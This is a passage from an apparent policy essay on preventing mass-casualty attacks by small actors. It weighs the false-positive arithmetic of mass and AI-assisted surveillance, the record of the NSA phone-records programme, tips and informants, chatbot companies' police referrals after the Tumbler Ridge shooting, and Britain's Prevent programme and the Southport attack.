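| Plotters | Plotters flagged | Harmless people flagged | Flags that are right | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | almost always all 3 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 on average |
| 300 | 297 | 300,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 30,000 | 29,700 | 300,000 | 1 in 11 | 300 |

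As capability spreads and plotters multiply, each flag is more likely to be right, so investigators clear fewer harmless people for every plotter they catch. Surveillance becomes more efficient in that sense. But at a miss rate of 1%, a hundredfold increase in plotters also raises the number missed from three to 300. Keeping that number at three would require a miss rate of 0.01%.

Lowering the miss rate usually means accepting more false positives. Such software typically gives each person a suspicion score and flags everyone above a cut-off, so a lower cut-off catches more plotters but also more harmless people. If plotters' scores and harmless people's scores follow bell curves of the same width, reducing the miss rate to 0.01% would raise the number of harmless people flagged from 300,000 to about 13 million. About one flag in 450 would then be right, so most of the gain from the higher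 base rate would disappear. A government can avoid this trade-off only with a better test, and verifying the new miss rate in the way described above would require 30,000 known plotters.

Easier methods also give the police less time to notice a plot. Suppose that the police have a 10% chance of noticing a plotter on each day of preparation, independent of the other days. They would catch 99.8% of plotters who needed 60 days, but only 47% of those who needed six. Deskilling therefore weakens surveillance even if surveillance technology does not change. If an attack took only an afternoon to prepare, stopping it would depend almost entirely on recognising the preparations at once.

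### What the telephone records achieved

The United States has tried searching a whole population's data for links to terrorism, though with far less information than a Panopticon would provide. From May 2006, under secret court orders, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' telephone calls and kept each record for five years. The records included the numbers, times and durations of calls, but not what people said. When analysts had reason to link a number to terrorism, they could examine its contacts, the contacts of those numbers, and one more round of contacts after that. If every number had a hundred different contacts, three steps would reach about a million numbers.

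After Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013, officials defended it along with the agency's other surveillance. New America's *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* quotes President Obama's claim that the information collected had averted at least 50 threats. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told Congress that this information had helped prevent more than 50 "potential terrorist events" in over 20 countries.

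The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, checked these claims against classified files. The intelligence agencies had listed 54 successes, but only twelve involved the telephone records. In five of the twelve, the records helped show that a known foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts. In seven they added or confirmed details, and in four they helped investigators sort leads quickly (some cases are counted more than once). In January 2014 the board reported finding no case in which the programme had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack.

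The records had arguably led investigators to one previously unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. New America found that the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before tapping his phone, although speed was a supposed advantage of bulk collection.

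Alexander had described the twelve cases in similar terms. According to the national security blog emptywheel, he said the records had helped in one "unique case", contributed in seven and turned up nothing of value in four. He counted the last four as useful because the NSA could report that result to the FBI. The board agreed that ruling out a connection can save investigators' time, and that a tool can be worth having even if it never supplies the decisive clue. It still recommended ending the programme because the FBI had obtained, or could have obtained, nearly all the same information by less intrusive means. Dice's *White House Rejects Agency's Slam of NSA Snooping* (2014) reported that the administration disagreed.

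New America examined 225 people charged in the United States with terrorism inspired by al-Qaeda since September 2001. The telephone records had helped start the investigations of at most 1.8% of them, or about four people. Surveillance under Section 702, a separate law that covers foreigners abroad, had a role in 4.4% of cases, and NSA surveillance under an unidentified authority had a role in 1.3%. In most cases, investigators began with informants, tips from the community or targeted intelligence. New America could not tell what had started the investigations of 62 people, or 28%, so the NSA's share could be considerably higher.

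Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, replied that criminal cases against people in America were the wrong place to look. The NSA is a foreign intelligence agency, and its best operation might disrupt a plot overseas without anyone facing an American court. Information can also matter after a case has begun, as when investigators of the Boston Marathon bombing would have wanted to know whether the bombers had called accomplices abroad. He added that 24 of the 105 incidents in the study predated 2006, when the law first allowed the programme in that form.

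These are good reasons to distrust New America's percentages, especially for Section 702. They weaken the board's findings much less, because the board examined the cases that the agencies had put forward and looked beyond how each investigation began. The board was also willing to credit surveillance that worked. In a second report, published in July 2014, it found that surveillance under Section 702 had first revealed unknown suspects or plots in about thirty cases. Under that law, the NSA collects the messages of particular foreigners, so it starts with someone it already has a reason to watch.

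The telephone programme may have been a poor test of complete coverage. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2015), Senator Richard Blumenthal said that the NSA had perhaps collected only 30% of calls. If those calls were a random sample, the NSA would have had both calls in a two-call chain between a suspect and an accomplice only 9% of the time.

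British agencies used similar data much more. In 2015 the domestic security service, MI5, made 20,042 applications to consult it, whereas NSA analysts began searches from about 300 numbers in 2012. David Anderson, a lawyer who reviewed these powers for the British government, concluded in 2016 that the agencies had proved their need for bulk phone data. Heavy use shows that investigators find such data convenient, but not how many attacks they would have missed without it.

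American experience gives little support to the idea that call records can reveal plotters whom nobody suspects. It is weaker evidence about a system that could detect someone building a weapon, because a call record shows only that two people were in contact.

### AI as the analyst

Until recently, governments could collect far more data than their staff could examine. In an interview quoted by New Savanna (2026), Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, recalled reading that one intelligence agency would need eight million analysts to properly process everything it collected. He could not say which agency it was. If the figure is even roughly right, a shortage of staff has protected people's privacy as much as any law, and AI removes that protection.

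In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of AI surveillance in the United States. He assumed that the country has 100 million security cameras and that an AI model examines one image from each every ten seconds. This would cost $30 billion a year, or roughly $90 per American. He expected the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold each year, which would reduce the cost to $30 million a year by 2029.

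His figure is already below Bostrom's $140, but it covers far less. It is for one still image every ten seconds from fixed cameras, with no sound, and excludes the cost of data storage and of the officers who would respond. He also assumes that the government can connect to all the cameras, most of which it doesn't own. The tenfold yearly fall may not continue.

False positives remain a problem even when analysis is cheap. Patel's cameras would produce about 315 trillion images a year. If the model wrongly flagged one image in a billion, it would raise 315,000 false alarms a year.

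Accuracy has improved greatly for some tasks. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition and reported ten false alerts. At that rate, scanning 300 million people once would produce about a thousand false alerts. But the police were comparing faces with a list of people they already wanted to find. Recognising a plotter whom nobody suspects requires judging intent from behaviour, and no public test appears to have measured how well AI systems do this.

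AI might help more with checking flagged people than with flagging them. If a model could read a flagged person's purchases and messages and clear the obvious mistakes, the 300,000 false positives in the example above would no longer require 17,000 investigators. The state would still have searched those people's private lives, and a model that cleared people too readily would also clear some plotters. Plotters could also use AI, for example to make their purchases look like those of an ordinary business.

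In early 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed over how far the government could use AI to surveil whole populations. The Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, wanted Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful use", according to the Hoover Institution. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance (WBUR, 2026). Nazzaro (2026), in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, reported that the company lost its government contract because of the dispute, which also led to a court fight over its designation as a national security threat.

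The word "lawful" mattered because American law permits much surveillance. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that police needed no warrant to record the numbers a criminal suspect dialled, because he had voluntarily given them to the telephone company. The police had recorded one man's numbers for at most two days, but the government later relied on that ruling to collect the phone records of nearly everyone for years. Reading everything a person has shared with companies used to be too much work to do for a whole country, so the law had less need to forbid it.

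OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), someone at OpenAI welcomed the scrutiny of the agreement, because abuse is harder to detect in classified work. The writer also argued that Americans don't need to give up their privacy to be safe, given the country's oceans, nuclear weapons and military budget. Those protect against other states but would do little to stop a resident from releasing a virus.

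### What could go wrong

Bostrom said little about the dangers of surveillance, explaining that they were already well known. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) objected that anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government should also look for unfamiliar harms. He was also sceptical of the danger from small groups, as he had yet to see a data series in which they became deadlier over time. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global risks, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

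Missing data of this kind is only weakly reassuring, since a new weapon could suddenly change the trend. But Hanson also warned that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that policies designed around extreme and unlikely scenarios may turn out badly. Both sides have extreme scenarios, and he doubted that anyone could weigh them reliably.

The worst scenario that mass surveillance could lead to is a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Bostrom accepted that better surveillance could help despots resist rebellion. Tabarrok (2022) went further in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, arguing that a global surveillance state might increase existential risk. A reader replied that Bostrom had discussed these dangers himself. That is true, but acknowledging a danger is different from comparing it with the benefits.

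Sotos's model allows a rough comparison between the danger of total surveillance and the danger it would prevent. Without counter-measures, the model put the ten-year risk of civilisation ending at 0.05% at the specialist stage, 4.9% at the practitioner stage and 99.3% at the public stage. Suppose total surveillance would remove that risk entirely but carry a 1% chance per decade of permanent worldwide tyranny, which would be as bad as the end of civilisation. Building the system would then make the overall risk twenty times higher at the specialist stage, but cut it to a fifth at the practitioner stage and to about a hundredth at the public stage. The 1% is invented, and the chance of tyranny might be many times higher.

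Lesser abuses are much more likely. At the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, Senator Chuck Grassley complained that the Justice Department had not prosecuted any of the few NSA employees who wilfully misused their surveillance powers. Senators also heard that the judge who first approved the collection of telephone records had written no opinion explaining why it was legal. The law only required the Attorney General to send Congress written opinions, so legislators did not learn the legal basis for the programme.

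Surveillance can also change the behaviour of people nobody intends to punish. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting from the 1979 ruling, worried about members of unpopular political groups and journalists with confidential sources. Bostrom feared that people who thought everything was on the record would become guarded and conventional. This would be a serious harm even if no official ever abused the system. It would also be hard to notice, because nobody can count the people who decided not to join a protest.

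Finally, some countries would refuse to watch their citizens. Bostrom compared such a state, whose constitution might protect privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists. He argued that if a single attack could kill billions, other states could not accept even one refusal. If 95% of the world's population lived under perfect surveillance and attackers were spread evenly, the remaining 5% would still make a twentieth of the original attempts, and more if attackers moved there. Bostrom's solution was a world authority strong enough to compel every state, but this would also remove the last places where people could escape a tyranny.

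### Proposed safeguards

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the writer David Brin proposed letting citizens watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them. He thought cheap cameras would spread in any case, and that laws limiting their use to officials would give people only the illusion of privacy. If everyone could use them, citizens could catch those who abused their power. The security expert Bruce Schneier answered in 2008 that this ignores differences in power. Even if a police officer and a citizen each hold the other's personal information, only the officer can make an arrest. Brin rejected this criticism.

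Two-way transparency would probably expose some abuses, as videos of police violence have. But letting citizens inspect the police would also let attackers see where the police are looking, and footage of somebody making a weapon could teach others how to make one.

Leong (2020), in *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, proposed a narrower system that would react only to threats above a certain scale and might prevent people from seeing anything else. Such software could examine a person's activity and immediately delete the data if it found nothing. A blackmailer or future dictator would then have much less to search. But investigators could not consult the deleted data after an attack, one of the uses Wittes had defended, and auditors would have little evidence of what the software had missed.

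In the discussion that followed, a student of information science objected that governments would soon want the same system for ordinary terrorism and then for other purposes. The student added that people would probably not trust the system's guarantees, so they would still behave as if someone were watching. The student preferred targeted measures, such as recording sales of synthetic biology equipment. Leong replied that limited measures work well enough for guns but would probably fail once one person could kill thousands or millions.

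Bostrom suggested technical limits on the authorities. Several independent bodies would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He also imagined sending anonymised footage to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities would receive the full version only if at least ten of them voted for an investigation.

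If each citizen independently had a 5% chance of wrongly voting to investigate harmless footage, only about 3% of false alarms would reach the jury's threshold, cutting the 300,000 in the earlier example to about 8,500. Screening them would take 30 million viewings, or one for every ten people in the country. But all 100 citizens would see the same misleading clip, so their mistakes would often coincide. Few of them could tell a dangerous laboratory procedure from a safe one, and the footage might teach the wrong person how to carry out a dangerous one.

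All of these safeguards need somebody outside the system to check that it works as promised. The telephone programme had oversight from the start, and fifteen judges of a secret court renewed it, but public debate began only after Snowden broke the law by disclosing it. The board's later review was careful and well informed, though its members split three to two over whether the programme was legal. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, nine years after the court first approved it. In January 2025, President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. Independent oversight can correct a surveillance programme, but it may be slow, and a government can weaken it.

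### Watching everyone at the three stages

At the specialist stage, a government has no good reason to watch everyone. If it applied the software from the earlier example only to the 500 people capable of an attack, it would expect to flag at most one harmless person. If it applied the software to a country of 300 million, it would flag 300,000 people and almost certainly find no plotter, because people without the means cannot yet carry out the attack. Vetting and monitoring laboratory staff is cheaper and fairer than watching everyone.

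The same is true at the practitioner stage, if the authorities can identify most of the trained people. Screening 50,000 of them would wrongly flag about 50. Bostrom's argument about timing is strongest at this stage, because a government that waited for the public stage might not have the years it needs to build a wider system. Governments could compromise by preparing the parts that are hardest to abuse, such as equipment tracking, and settling the legal limits before a crisis.

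By the public stage, surveillance has one advantage over the controls described earlier, because once everyone is watched, the burden stops growing even if more people become capable of mass harm. But that burden is already enormous, and the software would flag eight million harmless people if it were applied to eight billion. The interception rate also has to keep rising. Even 99% would not be enough for long against attacks that could end civilisation, though it would prevent nearly all the deaths from lesser attacks.

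No existing system comes close to intercepting 99% of attacks by strangers, and some attacks would be especially hard to intercept. A person writing malicious software looks much like any other programmer, though Bostrom pointed out that tags would let officers see everything on the screen. A pathogen can spread from the moment of release, so police who arrive an hour late can arrest the attacker, but disease monitoring and medicine would have to deal with the outbreak.

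## Tips, informants and reports of suspicious transactions

Police can also learn of a plot without watching everyone, when a relative, accomplice, shopkeeper or informant notices something and reports it. Investigators then look closely at one person and leave almost everyone else alone. This works only if the plotter has let somebody see something.

### How police learn of plots

Strom, Hollywood and colleagues (2011), in *Building on Clues*, collected 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, nearly all of them intended to kill or injure people. Attackers carried out 18, and the authorities stopped the other 68, or about 80%. The first clue came from members of the public in 20 of the 68, federal law enforcement in another 20, state or local police in 15, and intelligence work in 13.

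The most common first clue was a report of a specific plot, in 29 cases. In twelve of these, a member of the public reported the plot, and in another twelve the plotter asked an undercover agent or informant for help. Three plotters were discovered when they looked for partners online, and two threatened their targets directly. Police found twelve more plots while investigating other crimes, such as robberies and parole violations. Links to another investigation or to intelligence files led to a full inquiry in only three cases.

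Dahl's *The Plots that Failed* (2011) also found that most plots fail because the authorities obtain "very precise information about specific plots", usually through domestic police and security work. Analysts who piece together faint clues stop far fewer. New America's study of terrorism cases, described earlier, is consistent with this.

All these counts leave out plots that never became public. According to a Belfer Center policy brief, intelligence successes get less publicity than failures, and several public databases exclude foiled attacks. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercounted plots that intelligence agencies stopped quietly or that attackers abandoned. Some of the foiled plots may also have posed little danger, since a person who asks an informant for explosives might never have found any elsewhere.

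The 80% figure also depends on which plots the study counted. It left out more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups, partly because police give such attacks lower priority. The authorities had stopped none of these attacks beforehand, and including them would lower the share of plots stopped to about 31%. The 80% therefore describes only the kinds of plot that police try hardest to stop.

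### What lone attackers give away

*Leakage* is an attacker's deliberate or accidental disclosure of intent before the attack. *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization* gives examples such as telling others about a plan, sharing information about weapons and expressing violent intent online.

Someone has to recognise the leak and act on it. Almost a year before the Columbine massacre, police received a complaint that one of the killers was bragging online about building bombs. They found a small bomb near his home that matched one he had described, and drafted a search warrant request, but never carried out the search. The father of a Nigerian man who tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 had already told American officials about his son's extremist views and possible travel to Yemen. Strom and colleagues found that the authorities had had an earlier clue or contact in seven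 of the 18 attacks that went ahead. In four of the seven, they had apparently failed to pursue the clue fully or pass it on.

People acting alone were behind 35 of the 86 plots. Nearly 30% of those plots reached execution, compared with 16% of plots by groups. Chance could explain the difference because the numbers are small, and lone attackers may also choose simpler attacks, which give other people less to notice. But the authorities stopped about seven in ten of the known lone plots, which means that many lone attackers are less secretive than the term suggests.

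### Why a team is easier to catch

Suppose each member of a plot has a 20% chance of giving it away, whether by talking, making a careless purchase or having second thoughts. If these chances are independent, a group of n people keeps the secret with probability 0.8^n. A group of ten stays secret 11% of the time, a group of five 33%, a pair 64% and a lone actor 80%. If a new technology let one person do the work of ten, the share of plots that stayed secret would rise about sevenfold, even if each person's chance of giving the plot away stayed at 20%.

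Real groups can keep secrets better than the formula predicts. It gives Aum Shinrikyo's inner circle of about a dozen a 7% chance of secrecy, yet the cult pursued its weapons for years. The American figures also suggest that leaks are not independent. If they were, and 30% of people acting alone escape detection, only 9% of pairs would escape it, and even fewer larger groups, but 16% of the group plots went ahead. Groups can choose loyal members and watch them, and Aum killed a member who wanted to leave.

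Lone attackers often have people around them who know something. If one relative knows of the plan and has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that it stays secret is 80%. If three relatives know and each independently has the same chance of reporting it, that falls to 51%. In the Palm Springs case, relatives knew about the "experiments" in the garage but told no official. The chance of a tip therefore depends on how many people know enough to worry and whether they are willing to call the police.

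A plotter who works alone still has no accomplices, the people most likely to know about the plot. Of the 86 plots in Strom and colleagues' sample, 68 were foiled, and 15 of those came to light because the plotter approached an undercover agent or informant, or looked for partners online. If those 15 plotters had needed no help, and nothing else had exposed them, the authorities would have stopped 62% of the plots instead of 79%.

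An AI model can replace an expert or accomplice who might have gone to the police. The company that runs a closed model can report suspicious users instead, but when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no company sees what they ask it.

### Sellers, banks and platforms

Some laws require businesses to report suspicious transactions. For example, the European rules on explosives ingredients give sellers and online marketplaces 24 hours to report a suspicious purchase. Grounds for suspicion include a customer being unable to explain what a chemical is for or wanting an unusual quantity.

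American cases give some reason to doubt that sellers will notice much. The first clue to the 68 foiled plots was never a report of someone stockpiling weapons or materials, although searches often found stockpiles later. This is puzzling because most attacks require such supplies, and Strom and colleagues could not explain it. Perhaps the purchases looked ordinary, or nobody had told sellers what to look for. The study's cases end in 2009, so they can't show how well the later European rules work.

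Banks have a similar duty under money-laundering laws, and generally may not tell the customer that they have made a report. These reports are better suited to detecting organisations that move a lot of money, as Aum did, than a person living on savings, because the cost of a few sacks of fertiliser would hardly stand out on a bank statement.

Online platforms have fewer duties. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. American federal law does not generally require platforms to report planned violence.

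Feltes (2021), in *CBRN Threats, Counter-Terrorism, and Collective Moral Responsibility*, argued that sellers and ordinary citizens share a responsibility to help prevent attacks, even when the law doesn't require it. He studied three poisonous or radioactive substances found in common products: ricin, phosphine and americium. None is likely to kill on a large scale, but an attack with one could cause great fear and disruption. Feltes based this responsibility on a "No Means to Harm" principle, under which people should not provide others with the means to do harm. A hardware shop should therefore report suspicious purchases, and social media users should flag weapon manuals.

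Using Germany as his main example, Feltes found that manufacturers, sellers, internet companies and citizens often do not know their responsibilities, and that security agencies miss chances to involve them. He proposed a joint centre where these groups and the government would assess threats, agree on tasks and make sure each group could carry them out. This would help with the stockpiling problem if ignorance of these responsibilities was the cause. But a shop assistant can hardly be responsible for recognising a dangerous purchase that looks like any other, and more dangerous purchases will look ordinary if weapons can be made from common ingredients.

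### When a chatbot user alarms the company

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, first at home and then at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the year before. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that an automated system flagged descriptions of gun violence in June 2025 and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police.

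OpenAI decided against reporting the account to the police. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI's rules required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company thought the account did not meet that standard. OpenAI also said that it tries not to report people too readily, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns.

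The attacker evaded the ban with a second ChatGPT account. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that the company discovered this account only after police had named the attacker. A ban without a referral can therefore leave the danger in place and prompt the user to be more careful.

Others had also seen warning signs. Roblox, a gaming platform, had banned an account linked to a simulated shooting spree, and police had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. A referral from OpenAI would have given the police another reason to investigate, but nobody can tell whether it would have prevented the killings.

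The business news outlet The Logic reported that Canadian ministers threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not change its procedures. In a letter to the AI minister that month, OpenAI promised the Canadian police a direct point of contact. The Logic also reported that OpenAI said that, under its revised rules, it would now refer the account it had banned in June. The minister announced that the company would also apply the new rules to older cases, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this.

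OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how the company now handles such cases. Staff investigate signs of serious harm using set criteria, consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases, and notify the police if they find an imminent and credible risk. This wording is similar to the standard that the June account did not meet, so the change must be mainly in how staff interpret the wording.

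OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Readers cannot tell from the number alone how many of those users were dangerous, or how many dangerous users the company missed. OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The most useful figures would be how often police found a real threat, and how many later attackers the company had flagged but not referred.

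### Liability and over-reporting

British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and victims' families have also sued. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the attorney general complained that the company would not give the province the attacker's conversations. It is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to warn anyone. Therapists in many American states must act on a patient's credible threat because the two have a special relationship. The law professor Bryan Choi explains in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* that current law does not recognise the same relationship between a chatbot and its user. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, calls the lack of rules on what AI companies must do after detecting alarming behaviour a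 "governance gap".

Making companies pay damages when they fail to report an attacker would give them a reason to look harder, but it could also make them report far too many people. Suppose a referral costs a company $100 in staff time, and failing to report an attacker would cost it $10 million. The company would save money by reporting anyone with more than a one in 100,000 chance of attacking. Nearly everyone just above that threshold would be harmless, and they and the police would bear most of the burden of the mistaken reports. A law could protect companies from liability if they follow a fair procedure in good faith, whether or not they report, though this would also weaken the incentive to catch difficult cases.

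Chatbot companies find it especially hard to judge which users are dangerous. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher quoted by TechCentral.ie, says that current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist inventing a murder or a scientist researching pathogens from someone planning a crime. He thinks a company can identify a credible threat only from patterns across several sessions. But looking for those patterns would require the company to examine more of its users' private conversations, and people who want help with violent or suicidal thoughts may stop asking for it if they expect a visit from the police. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, adds that AI companies lack a therapist's training and professional accountability, and that biased software could flag members of minority groups more often.

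Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, would rather make companies disclose more about their practices than require them to report more users. Others have proposed independent bodies that would set reporting rules and assess threats while protecting users' anonymity. Such a body would have less reason than a company to report someone just to avoid a lawsuit. But it would have to work quickly and need access to some of the same private conversations.

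Over-reporting is a problem for tips from any source. The police and intelligence staff whom Strom and colleagues interviewed tended to pass upwards any report that seemed at all suspicious, which could fill federal databases with useless entries. Local agencies rarely learned what became of their reports, so they could not improve later ones. Telling them whether a report was useful would help, even if the details had to remain secret.

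Stigma can also reduce the number of good tips. Tips from the public and informants helped stop about 40% of the foiled plots, and the people who know about plots are often close to extremist movements. Strom and colleagues warn that profiling by race, religion or ideology damages their trust. Someone worried about a brother is also more likely to call if it might lead to help for him, not only his arrest.

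### Tips at the three stages

At the specialist stage, tips work well against teams. The experts know one another, there are few suppliers, and police can take every report about one of 500 people seriously. If an attack needs ten people and every leak leads to an arrest, the interception rate in the example above is 89%, which would reduce the ten-year risk in Sotos's model from 0.05% to about 0.005%. A lone insider is much harder to catch, and the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on one.

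By the practitioner stage, a smaller team may be enough. With five people instead of ten, the interception rate falls to 67%, and each attempt is three times as likely to stay secret. Interception still cuts the ten-year risk from 4.9% to about 1.6%, a large reduction for a fairly small burden. Training employers and specialist suppliers is therefore worthwhile, since they can recognise some warning signs.

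At the public stage, one person can do everything with ordinary purchases. Relatives and neighbours can still notice, and their number grows with the number of capable people, unlike the number of police officers. Mistaken reports also increase. If one capable person in a hundred were mistakenly reported once each year, police would have 50,000 reports to check, compared with five at the specialist stage.

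If tips stopped 20% of attempts, the ten-year risk would be 98%, barely below the 99.3% without them. Even if police stopped 70%, as they did with the known American plots by people acting alone, the risk would be about 78%. If the attacks were ones that civilisation can survive, stopping 70% would prevent most of the deaths.

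## Treatment, threat assessment and programmes to turn people away from violence

When a tip reaches the police, the person it concerns has often committed no crime. Officers can close the file, keep watching, or try to change what the person wants. In *threat assessment*, police and clinicians judge together, case by case, whether a person is moving towards violence, and they manage that person accordingly. Much of this management is ordinary help, such as psychiatric care, a mentor or somewhere to live. Britain has a national programme of this kind, called Prevent, and publishes detailed figures on it.

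### One case from referral to closure

Suppose a 19-year-old student tells his college tutor that he admires a man who carried out a massacre and would like to outdo him. The student has stopped taking medication for psychosis, is sleeping on a friend's sofa and legally owns a shotgun. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), the tutor should check the concern with the college's safeguarding lead, then send the police a referral form. A referral does not give the student a criminal record.

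Specialist officers assess how easily others could draw him into supporting terrorism and how likely he is to commit it. They can close the case, or refer him to other services or to a *Channel* panel. The local authority chairs the panel, which can include police, teachers, social workers and mental health staff. The panel might get him back into psychiatric treatment, find him a room and give him a mentor. The police license shotguns, so they can revoke his certificate and make him give up the gun whether or not he agrees.

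The panel reviews a participant's progress every month and closes the case when it sees no further risk of radicalisation. Officials check on the participant at least twice more, six and twelve months later, and the participant can return to the programme if the concerns recur.

The student can refuse nearly all of this. Channel needs his consent, or a parent's if he is under 18. If he says no, the police can manage the risk with other agencies, but they cannot make him talk to a mentor. Doctors can have him detained in hospital if he has a serious enough mental disorder and detention is needed for his health or safety or to protect others. That would cover some people with untreated psychosis, but not someone who is only angry and fascinated by massacres.

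The police can arrest someone if they find evidence of a crime. In *The Southport Inquiry*, a statement to Parliament in April 2026, the home secretary, Mahmood, said that planning a terrorist attack was an offence but planning an attack without an underlying ideology was not. She promised a law to make that an offence too.

### Who refuses and who is missed

The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) gives figures for England and Wales in the year to March 2025.

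| Step | Number | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 8,778 | 100% |
| Discussed by a Channel panel | 1,727 | 20% |
| Taken on by Channel | 1,472 | 17% |
| Known to have consented to support | 767 | 9% |

Another 616 people, 45% of those whose answer was recorded, refused support. Someone who has decided to kill has more reason than most to refuse, so the programme may miss a larger share of future attackers than of everyone else.

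Referrals have since risen further, to 10,293 in the year to September 2025, 39% more than the year before, according to The National's *Record rise in people referred to UK's Prevent deradicalisation programme* (2026). Bro Radio's *Record number of referrals to counter-terror programme as cases surge* reports that Channel took on 18% of them.

The National Audit Office's *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high* reports that police judged 78% of people referred to Prevent ineligible for Channel, usually because officers saw no risk of radicalisation. The police directed most of the referrals they closed towards other services, and escalated a few because the risk was already too high for Prevent. But the other service is often the one that raised the concern. The Children's Commissioner for England found that at least 65% of the children's cases referred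 by schools and colleges went back to education when the police closed them.

Prevent was built around ideology, but the auditors found that 30% of referrals involved a clear, dominant extremist ideology, down from 73% in 2017. STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* reports 818 referrals in the latest year for a fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks. These people resemble idiosyncratic actors, the type Torres suspected was most common among those who might attempt mass harm. The Home Office and the counter-terrorism police have not agreed when such a person should qualify for Channel.

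An independent commission wanted to solve this by making Prevent part of a wider programme against violence, according to Black Country Radio's *UK's Prevent counter-terrorism strategy is no longer keeping the country safe* (2025). That would remove the gap between services, but it would also bring in many more people, and a smaller share of them would ever attempt a massacre.

### The Southport attacker

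On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and tried to kill eight other children and two adults. He used a knife, but he had also bought castor beans and laboratory equipment and made a crude preparation of the poison ricin.

His schools had referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021. According to The Political Quarterly, the first referral came after he admitted taking a knife to his former school on many occasions, intending to stab someone. Police closed all three cases without sending them to Channel. Mahmood said they had considered him unsuitable because he had no fixed ideology, contrary to the guidance at the time, and had looked at each referral separately.

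The Southport Inquiry (2026), led by the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford, concluded that all three referrals should have gone to a panel. Its main criticism was that the police, social services, mental health services and Prevent each assumed that somebody else was responsible for the danger he posed. Fulford described an "inappropriate merry-go-round" of referrals, assessments and closed cases. A forensic mental health service for young people closed his case in March 2020 without a structured assessment of the risk to others. Staff often excused his behaviour because of his autism, and focused more on his vulnerability than on the harm he might do. Early warnings were lost as files moved between agencies, so later incidents, such as carrying a knife on a bus in 2022, looked less serious than they were.

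The regional counter-terrorism police, CTPNW (2025), accepted that they should have consulted the specialist hub that advises on mental health and done more to get his browsing history from his school. The government now requires a senior officer to approve the closure of repeat referrals.

Better handling might have stopped the Southport attacker, but a place on Channel does not guarantee prevention, because a person can pass every check and become dangerous years later, or conceal the danger throughout. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025) examines his case alongside that of Ali Harbi Ali, whose school referred him in 2014. Channel took Ali on and closed his case in 2015 after judging the risk low. A police review a year later found nothing of concern. In 2021 Ali murdered the MP Sir David Amess.

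### Mental illness among attackers

In *A False Dichotomy?*, Corner and Gill (2015) compared 119 lone terrorists with 119 who had belonged to groups. They found a history of mental illness in 38 of the lone terrorists (32%) and four of the group members (3%). Part of the difference may come from the sources, since journalists and courts look harder for illness in people who acted alone. But groups also have a reason to reject recruits who seem unstable, and nobody screens a lone attacker.

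If new tools let one person do the work of a team, more of the people able to cause mass harm will be outside organisations like Aum Shinrikyo. The share of attackers with a mental illness could then rise towards the 32% that Corner and Gill found among lone-actor terrorists, which would make psychiatric care more relevant than it was against such organisations.

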